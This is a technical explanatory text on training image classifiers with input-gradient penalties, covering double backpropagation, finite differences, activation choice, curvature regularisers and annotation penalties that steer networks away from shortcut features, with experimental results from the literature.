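Training with a gradient penalty requires second derivatives, because the objective contains a derivative with respect to the input and the optimiser must differentiate that objective with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes the resulting gradient exactly, while finite differences approximate it with ordinary backward passes. With either method, training can fail if the activation function or learning rate is unsuitable, or if the penalty is too strong.

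### Double backpropagation

With an ℓ1 penalty of strength `lam`, training proceeds as follows:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    losses  = cross_entropy(model(x), y)      # one loss per image
    g       = gradient of sum(losses) with respect to x, keeping the graph
    penalty = sum of |g| over the pixels of each image
    total   = mean(losses + lam * penalty)
    update the weights using the gradient of total with respect to the weights
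```

To compute `g`, the software works backwards from the losses to the pixels. It must record the operations in this pass, which it normally doesn't do, because the penalty depends on the weights through those operations. In PyTorch, a deep learning library, the option `create_graph=True` turns on this recording. The last line then runs backwards through both the forward pass and the recorded backward pass.

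For a squared ℓ2 penalty, the second pass computes

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2^2 = 2\sum_i g_i\,\nabla_\theta g_i$$

For an ℓ1 penalty, sign($g_i$) replaces $2g_i$. With either penalty, the result is a single weighted sum, so one backward pass computes it without building the full matrix of second derivatives.

Two details can change the strength of the penalty without causing an error. If the code differentiates the mean loss of a batch of 256 images instead of the sum, every input gradient is 256 times too small, and a squared penalty is 65,536 times too small. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each image's activations using statistics of the whole batch, so the gradient for one image also includes its effect on the losses of the others.

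In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. They also warned that it enlarges the computational graph and that software did not always support second derivatives for every operation.

### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks in 2019, and replaced the exact gradient norm with a measured change in the loss:

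```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    g      = gradient of sum(losses at x) with respect to x
    d      = g / (l2 norm of g), per image; 0 where g is 0
    treat d as a constant
    change = (losses at x + h*d  -  losses at x) / h
    total  = mean(losses at x + lam * change^2)
    update the weights using the gradient of total with respect to the weights
```

The direction $d$ is the unit vector along the gradient, so for a small step $h$ the change in the loss per unit of distance is approximately $g \cdot d = \|g\|_2$. Treating $d$ as a constant removes the need for second derivatives. This loses no accuracy to first order, because the derivative of $\|g\|_2$ with respect to the weights is the same as that of $g \cdot d$ with $d$ held fixed. Finlay and Oberman used $h = 0.01$ and measured a speed-up over double backpropagation of about 10% on MNIST-sized networks and about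 50% on CIFAR-10 networks.

The approximation has an error, and the error is useful. Expanding the loss to second order gives

$$\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h} \approx \|g\|_2 + \frac{h}{2}\,d^\top H d$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $d^\top H d$ is the curvature along $d$. A loss that bends upwards along the gradient therefore incurs a larger penalty than a straight one with the same slope. In the logistic example of the previous section, the exact ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 0.273. A step of 0.01 gives 0.276 and a step of 0.5 gives 0.455, with the excess coming entirely from the bend in the loss.

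With $h = 0.01$, this extra pressure is weak in the example, about 1% of the gradient norm. It also acts along only one direction, and a loss that bends downwards lowers the penalty. Even so, Finlay and Oberman estimated that ω, the worst first-order error, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 was 1.80 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0.02 for one trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty. They did not report ω for a network trained with the exact penalty, so it is unknown how much the finite-difference error contributed to this drop.

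For ℓ∞ attacks, the method sets $d = \mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of input values. The squared change is then approximately $\|g\|_1^2/N$ rather than $\|g\|_1^2$. On CIFAR-10, where $N$ is 3,072, copying λ = 1 from this method into an exact squared ℓ1 penalty therefore makes the penalty 3,072 times too strong.

Small steps can also be lost to rounding. In the ℓ∞ version, each CIFAR-10 pixel moves by only 0.00018. Half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding would erase the change. This part of the computation therefore needs full precision. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random units, both loss evaluations must switch off the same units. Otherwise, dividing by $h$ multiplies the random difference between the two losses by 100.

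Double backpropagation has since proved practical on larger models. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba used it to train a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on the full ImageNet dataset with eight GPUs.

### Why ReLU networks fit the penalty badly

The input gradient of a ReLU network's logits jumps at the boundaries between linear regions of the input space. Double backpropagation differentiates this gradient, but the derivatives it computes do not account for the jumps.

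The problem appears even in a single hidden unit with output $\sigma(wx + b)$. Its input gradient is $w\,\sigma'(wx+b)$, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to the bias $b$ is $w\,\sigma''(wx+b)$. For ReLU, $\sigma''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. With $w = 2$, $b = -1$ and $x = 0.4$, the unit is off and its input gradient is zero. Raising $b$ by 0.3 switches the unit on, and the gradient jumps to 2. The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero both before and after the jump, so the optimiser gets no signal that changing $b$ can change the input gradient.

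GeLU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, which replaces the kink with a smooth bend. With the same numbers, the input gradient is 0.685 and that gradient's derivative with respect to $b$ is 1.53, so the optimiser can lower the penalty by lowering $b$.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and made versions with ReLU, GeLU and SiLU, a similar smooth function that multiplies its input by a sigmoid. Replacing the activations cut clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned all versions for three epochs with the same recipe and random seed. They then trained one copy of each with an ℓ1 gradient penalty and another with three-step PGD, for 50 epochs, with batch normalisation in evaluation mode. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255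 on ImageNet:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives, so ReLU's lack of a second derivative does not affect it in the same way.

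The experiment used the same penalty weight for every activation, so it shows only that the ReLU network did badly at a strength that suited the others. A weaker penalty might have worked better for it. Penalised training can work with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman's penalised CIFAR-10 networks used ordinary ReLUs and still became much more robust. Finite differences may have helped, because the step from $x$ to $x + hd$ can cross a border between regions and so pick up the jump in the gradient, but none of these studies compares the two methods on otherwise identical ReLU networks.

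The choice of activation also affects adversarial training somewhat. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with adjustable activations and three forms of adversarial training. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest value of σ″ was between 4 and 10. The standard smooth functions GeLU and SiLU are well below that range, at about 0.8 and 0.5. One of the adjustable functions, $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, is SiLU at α = 1 and reaches the range at α = 8 to 20. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties. A steeper SiLU is worth trying with the penalty, but it is also closer to ReLU, so it could make the penalty harder to optimise.

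Vision transformers such as Swin already use smooth activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that this leaves little obvious reason to replace them. The paper treats smoother activations as an alternative to an input-gradient penalty for keeping gradient-based explanations stable, but the ResNet-50 experiment suggests that the two work best together.

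### Optimiser settings

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the objective

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\,L + \lambda_{\text{GN}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. In this formula σ is 0.225, the standard deviation used to standardise ImageNet pixels, so ε/σ is the attack budget in standardised units. They set the two weights to 0.5 and 0.5 for the ResNets, and to 0.8 and 1.2 for the Swin Transformer.

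The ratio of the weights matters far more than their size. Both models used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole objective by a constant changes almost nothing. By the first-order argument of the previous section, the ResNet setting corresponds to training on attacks of 4/255, and the Swin setting, with a ratio of 1.5, to 6/255.

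They found it extremely important to use an adaptive optimiser, such as AdamW, and a low learning rate during warm-up (the first few epochs). Without them, accuracy collapsed at the penalty strengths needed to compete with adversarial training, even in smooth networks. For Swin, they used a warm-up rate of $10^{-5}$, which is low but still ten times the $10^{-6}$ in the adversarial training recipe they started from. They halved the main learning rate from 0.00125 to 0.000625. For both architectures, they raised the penalty weight linearly from zero over the first five epochs.

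The large initial gradients explain much of this. On ImageNet validation images, a standard Swin Transformer had an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one. Multiplied by 4/255, the first figure gives a penalty of at least 61. A network that ignores its input and gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has zero input gradient, so its penalty is zero and its cross-entropy is log 1000, or 6.9. At full strength, the objective would therefore initially be lower for this constant classifier than for the pretrained network, and a few large steps could move the weights to such a classifier. Gradual warm-up gives the network time to reduce its gradients while it still classifies well.

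Label smoothing, also part of the recipe, may have helped. It lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9. If the code computes the penalty from these smoothed targets, the loss gradient vanishes when the predictions match them rather than when the network is certain, so inflating the logits no longer avoids the penalty.

### Choosing the strength

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained models with a range of λ values. Among those that kept at least 97% of clean validation accuracy, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on adversarial validation images. This rule explicitly limits how much clean accuracy can be lost for robustness, but both the threshold and the measure of adversarial accuracy need adjusting today.

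Their adversarial images were FGSM examples transferred from other models, which are a weak test. Accuracy under a short PGD attack on the model itself is a better criterion for the search, and AutoAttack can then be run on only the models that remain.

The 97% limit is also too strict for anyone who wants robustness at benchmark budgets. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, the ℓ1 penalty kept 97.8% of the undefended network's clean accuracy with λ = 0.1 and 95.1% with λ = 1. The rule would therefore select λ = 0.1, although robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 29.6% with that setting, against 41.3% with λ = 1. It would also reject the Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which kept 92.4% of clean accuracy. The acceptable loss depends on the application and is best chosen before the search begins.

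The weight of a plain ℓ1 penalty is an attack budget, so one can begin with λ = ε and then try values up to about twice as large. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the ratio of the two weights from 1.5 to 2.3 for Swin, robust accuracy rose from 51.6% to 52.5% and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. They obtained the second model by fine-tuning the first for another 30 epochs, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. For a squared penalty, the search should cover several powers of ten.

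Too strong a penalty has recognisable effects. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that more strongly penalised models took longer to reach high clean accuracy, and that over-penalised ones had equal clean and adversarial accuracy. Equal accuracies can look like perfect robustness, but a classifier that ignores its input also has them. Over-penalised models also tended to have equal input gradients for the log probabilities of all classes. Because probabilities sum to one, these gradients can be exactly equal only if they are all zero, which means that the prediction no longer depends on the image. A training loss stuck near $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 2.3 for ten classes, suggests the same failure. In the ReLU experiment above, clean accuracy fell sharply while robust accuracy hardly rose.

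### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the image, but an attacker also benefits if the slope increases nearby. Two related methods penalise that increase directly.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. They asked whether reducing the curvature alone would make a network robust. Their analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic function. If $c$ is the rise in the loss needed for a mistake and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

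$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right)$$

In the logistic example, the true ℓ2 distance is 0.87. The first-order estimate, which divides the loss gap by the gradient norm, is 2.07, and the quadratic formula gives 1.02. Most of the first-order estimate's error therefore comes from ignoring curvature.

Their method, CURE, adds γ times the following penalty to the loss:

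$$\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

CURE's penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a step of length $h$. Penalising curvature in every direction would take too much computation, so CURE uses one direction in which the curvature is usually high. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Because the penalty contains gradients, training with it still requires second derivatives.

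Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs with Adam, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. They raised $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and set γ to 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a wider network. The ResNet-18 reached 81.2% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while adversarial training reached 79.4% and 43.7%. A gradient-free attack lowered the wider network's accuracy less than PGD did, which is evidence against gradient masking.

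The local linearity regulariser (LLR), from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looks for the point within the budget where the first-order approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

This is the previous section's ω for a single image, but it counts errors in both directions. A few gradient steps from a random start find the worst δ. The objective is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,|\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)|$ at that δ, so it penalises both the bend in the loss and its slope. Qin and colleagues used softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, as the activation because the method assumes a smooth loss.

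The first term is effective even on its own because it also limits the slope. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so when the loss is already low, a steep slope has to flatten out nearby, making the loss nonlinear. Qin and colleagues derived a bound on the slope from γ under a local quadratic approximation. In a CIFAR-10 experiment without the slope term, LLR with two search steps reached 44.5% robust accuracy under their strongest attack. Adversarial training with two PGD steps reached 0%, because the network learned a jagged loss surface on which such a short attack fails. On ImageNet, they found that including the slope term worked better.

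With both terms and a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet using two search steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training using 30 steps. On the same hardware, LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 test images and predate AutoAttack. At 16/255, both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was only 51.2%.

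Qin and colleagues also retested CURE on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, the published CURE network kept 37.6% accuracy. Their version, trained with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule, kept 45.4%. They attribute the improvement in their retrained baselines largely to the schedule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of smooth activations.

On a smooth network, a plain gradient penalty removes most of the curvature at the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian for their Swin Transformers averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million with standard training. But curvature and gradient size grew faster in the penalised network along the path to an attacked image, so computing the penalty away from the clean image may help. Fine-tuning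 for ten epochs with the penalty computed on images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Computing it on PGD-attacked images gave 56.5%, but that run started from an adversarially trained network that already had 56.1%, and it requires attacks during training, which the plain penalty avoids.

### A penalty without input gradients

All these methods differentiate the loss with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes a penalty that avoids this by taking its directions from the activations in the forward pass.

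The construction starts from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$. For any particular vector $z$, taking absolute values has the same effect as a Householder reflection, which mirrors the vector in a plane:

$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)z$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector parallel to $z - |z|$. Substituting this expression for every ReLU layer turns the network, at the given input, into a product of affine maps and simple corrections. Expanding this product gives a part that is the same for all inputs and an input-dependent part whose rank is at most the number of ReLU layers, so the nonlinear behaviour is limited to a few directions.

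For each ReLU layer ℓ, the method takes the difference between the values after and before the activation, and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a change in the logits. The penalty is

$$\sum_\ell \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x) + \gamma\phi_\ell,\ \mathrm{softmax} f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits, CE is the cross-entropy and γ is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn afresh at each iteration. The network thus learns to keep its prediction when its logits move along these directions. Johnson and Rim rescale the penalty at every iteration so that it equals 1% of the ordinary loss.

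The experiments tested the method on MNIST with a small convolutional network whose max-pooling layers had been rewritten as ReLU layers. The corresponding input directions span only seven of the 784 dimensions, but removing them from AutoAttack's perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Training with this method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, compared with 110.5 for 40-step adversarial training and an estimated 13.4 for three-step adversarial training.

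The robustness results are more modest. Johnson and Rim measure ℓ2 budgets as a fraction of the image's own norm, and report that their model matches three-step adversarial training up to a budget of 0.02. But at that budget the undefended network still classified 98.6% of images correctly, against 99.0% for both defended ones, so a defence could add very little. At 0.10, accuracy was 71.5% without a defence, 88.5% with the new penalty and 92.8% with three-step training. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.15, half the usual MNIST budget, accuracy was 12.6% with the new penalty and 38.4% with three-step training. Johnson and Rim did not compare the method with an ordinary gradient penalty, and they do not claim that it works on higher-resolution images.

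## Penalising only the inputs an annotator marks as irrelevant

The penalties in the last two sections treat all inputs alike, while an annotation penalty applies only to those a person has marked as irrelevant. Its main use is against shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studied a typical case, a set of skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones appear beside a colourful patch. A network can score well on these images by detecting the patch, and its accuracy on similar test images will not reveal the problem.

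### The annotation loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give every training example an annotation mask $A_n$, with a one for each input that should not matter and a zero for the rest. The objective is

$$-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

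The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, in which $y_{nk}$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. The middle term takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps only the entries that the mask marks, and adds up their squares. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

An unannotated image has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the middle term. With a mask of ones, the term penalises the whole input gradient, as Drucker and Le Cun's penalty does, but for a different function of the output. That function is $-K$ times the uniform-target cross-entropy that Ross and Doshi-Velez later called certainty sensitivity. The squared penalty is therefore $K^2$ times as large as it would be for that cross-entropy, or 100 times with ten classes, so the two need different penalty strengths.

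With two classes, the gradient in the middle term is $(1-2p)\nabla_x m$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class and $m$ is the margin. In the earlier logistic example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 2, this is (−1.52, 0.76, −0.38). If the annotator marks only the first input, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$ is 2.32, and training can remove it by setting the first weight to zero while the other two grow in size to compensate. A mask of ones gives a penalty of 3.05 and pushes all three weights towards zero. But the factor $1-2p$ is zero at $p = 0.5$, so training can also reduce either penalty by making the network less certain, which means that even a partial mask can weaken the response to unmarked inputs.

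An annotator could instead mark the relevant inputs, and the loss could reward large gradients on them. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a relevant input should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, where no small change would alter the prediction. Also, no one knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is zero.

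Rewarding a network when its explanation highlights the relevant region also leaves the shortcut available. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested HINT, which uses such a reward, on clothing images with a planted shortcut. Test accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 58.2% with HINT and 89.4% with the annotation penalty. On a similar set of digits, however, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%.

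The penalty is deliberately soft. Deleting the marked pixels would treat every mask as exact, but hand-drawn masks are often inexact. Replacing the pixels requires choosing new values, and that choice depends on the kind of data. The gradient penalty avoids both problems, but it controls only how the classifier responds to small changes in the marked pixels.

### Setting its strength

Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda_1$. A validation set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcut, so networks that use the shortcut score well on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the annotation penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. The penalty is then large enough to steer the optimiser away from solutions that violate the masks, but small enough that the labels still influence training.

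When they varied $\lambda_1$, test accuracy was highest where the two terms started out similar in size, and a tenfold mismatch made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing. They used $\lambda_1 = 1{,}000$ for most of their experiments. Matching the terms is a substitute for testing on data without the shortcut. If even a small set of such data exists, accuracy on it is a more direct guide to choosing $\lambda_1$.

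### Planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data with known shortcuts, using a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. Decoy MNIST adds a 4 by 4 pixel grey square to a random corner of each digit image. The square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ in training images, which reveals the digit $y$, but is random in test images. On ordinary MNIST, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy MNIST, training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. When annotation masks marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its ordinary MNIST level.

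Each of the 100 examples in the Iris-Cancer dataset combines four flower measurements from the Iris dataset with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, and either set helps to predict the class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy. Removing the Iris measurements from the test examples cut this to 81%. When the masks marked those measurements as irrelevant during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

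Toy Color contains 5 by 5 pixel images that a network can classify by either of two rules. In the first class, the four corners share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the second class, neither is true. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. Masks marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included some annotated examples, 50 were enough. With intermediate numbers of masks or intermediate penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

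Masks can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When the masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when the training set was small, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the decoy tests with a convolutional network and found that the annotation penalty needed only a few dozen masks. They also tried masks that covered just the top half of each square. On digits, these half-masks raised test accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. On clothing images, half-masks raised it by 24.2 points and complete masks by 31.1. Half-masks worked surprisingly well, given that the uncovered half still showed the shade. One likely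 reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that stops responding to the top of a square also stops responding to the bottom.

The penalty could also repair a network that had already learned the shortcut. When Friedrich and colleagues switched it on after 50 epochs of ordinary training, test accuracy dropped and then rose sharply.

### Searching for other rules without masks

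Often nobody knows which inputs are misleading. For such cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a search that generates its own masks:

1. Train a network without masks.
2. For each training example, mark every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one in that example.
3. Train a new network with these masks, so that it has to rely on other inputs.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

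The result is a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert then decides which one uses the right evidence. On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, which is consistent with the data containing only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy for ordinary MNIST. On Iris-Cancer, later networks relied less on the Iris measurements and did worse in training but better in testing.

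The search finds alternative networks but does not identify the best one. On Decoy MNIST, the last networks in the series began to use the squares again for some images. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable. Training accuracy is not enough to choose between the networks, because relying on a shortcut often raises it. The annotator therefore has to inspect several networks instead of drawing masks.

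### Leaves on agar

A planted square has a known position, separate from the real evidence. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves that biologists had infected with a fungus. With hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, the networks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%. This was suspiciously high because some infected leaves showed no visible symptoms.

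Explanations showed that, for infected leaves, the network relied on the agar under the leaves, which reflected light differently in the two groups. A biologist then marked the background as irrelevant. Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to gradients at the last convolutional layer, where they correspond to Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse heat maps from that layer. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the heat maps now highlighted the leaf tissue, including the disease spots.

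They had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the test images. When the new background was the average colour of non-leaf regions, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When it was the average colour of whole images, accuracy was 50% for the original and 82% for the corrected one. On ordinary colour photographs, no penalty strength they tried made the network fully ignore the background. They attribute this to the data, because the hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record.

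### Skin lesions and rival methods

The results on skin photographs conflict. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour was unlike skin. They then compared networks on test images without patches, using the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most malignant lesions and raises few false alarms. The score was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.46 with the annotation penalty. But memory limits forced them to train the penalised network in batches of 16 and prevented a wide search for good settings, so the penalty may be able to do better.

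Friedrich and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on skin images with ordinary training (88.4%) as with the penalty (88.1%). Accuracy can hide poor performance on malignant images here, since nearly nine in ten images in Rieger and colleagues' version of the data are benign.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy separately for each group of images. The annotation penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. Accuracy on benign lesions with a patch also rose, from 96.5% to 99.0%. The penalised network therefore classified more images in every group as benign, which accounts for part of the apparent gain. The accuracy gap between benign lesions with and without a patch shrank only from 41 to 32 percentage points, so the network probably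 still relied on the patch to some extent.

Rieger and colleagues' own method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), uses contextual decomposition as the explanation instead of gradients. It splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. The logits are then the sum of these two parts, and the loss penalises the part due to the marked pixels. CDEP computes this penalty in the forward pass, so training needs no second derivatives, and one can fine-tune the last layers of a large network without computing gradients for the rest.

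On the skin images, CDEP achieved an F1 score of 0.61. A network trained without the images that had patches scored 0.59, so using the masks was little better than deleting those images. CDEP's clearest advantage was on digits whose colour identified the class in training but misled the network in testing. Ordinary training and the annotation penalty both left test accuracy at 0.2%, while CDEP reached 31.0%. No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, since both are in the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of individual pixels, which on their own carry colour but not shape.

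The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues covers six methods. Besides CDEP and HINT, it includes versions of the annotation penalty that replace input gradients with Grad-CAM or with influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. The sixth adds counterexamples, copies of training images with random values in the marked pixels. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Decoy digits (%) | Decoy clothing (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
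|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Annotation penalty, input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Annotation penalty, Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Annotation penalty, influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

The original penalty had the highest accuracy on decoy clothing and came within 0.3 percentage points of the best result on the other two tests. No method improved accuracy on skin lesions.

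Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the masks' content mattered by placing them where there was neither a digit nor a square. A sound method should gain almost nothing from such masks. The annotation penalty gained 3.3 points on the decoy digits, compared with 19.9 from correct masks. CDEP gained 17.8 points from the meaningless masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so most of its benefit there seems to come from a general effect of the penalty rather than from the annotations.

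Friedrich and colleagues found that explanations improved most when measured with the same method that the training had penalised. On decoy digits, input-gradient maps highlighted 23.1% of the decoy square after ordinary training and none of it after training with the annotation penalty. Grad-CAM maps of the same penalised network still highlighted 13.3% of the square. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the image, highlighted 32.1%. A clean input-gradient map is therefore weak evidence that a network trained with this penalty ignores the shortcut.

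### Flat at one point, steep nearby

An input gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, but a shortcut usually involves large ones, such as the presence or absence of a patch. Suppose a marked input $u$ contributes $\min(u, 1)$ to the score. At $u = 3$ the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero, and so is the penalty, but changing $u$ to zero lowers the score by 1.

Heo and colleagues proved a version of this objection for Gaussian processes, a family of flexible regression models. Their model has two inputs, the second of which is irrelevant, and they force the gradient with respect to that input to be zero at every training point. The prediction can still change when the irrelevant input changes, by an amount that grows with the size of the change and with how quickly the model's functions can vary. The constraint holds away from the training points only if the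 whole function is very smooth, which can make the model worse at its task.

A small neural network behaved the same way. With an annotation penalty and no weight decay, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input near the training points but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

One reply is to measure importance over longer distances. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which compare an image $x$ with random training images $x'$:

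$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the output and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the method takes gradients along the lines between images. In the example above, with a comparison value of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and zero after that. The importance of $u$ is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the change in the score. Erion and colleagues found that one random comparison per image at each training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

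Rieger and colleagues found that expected gradients ran too slowly and used too much memory to be applied to the skin images. Erion and colleagues reply that the reported difference in speed came from errors in the reimplementation of expected gradients, and that their method often trains faster than CDEP.

Erion and colleagues used expected gradients mainly for attribution priors, which are penalties that encode a general expectation about explanations and need no masks. Their examples include the expectations that neighbouring pixels have similar importance, that related genes do, and that a few features account for most of the total importance.

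- On CIFAR-10, the prior for neighbouring pixels more than doubled accuracy under heavy random noise, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.
- The gene prior improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. With a randomised gene network in place of the real one, the benefit disappeared.
- The prior for few features improved predictions of ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients.

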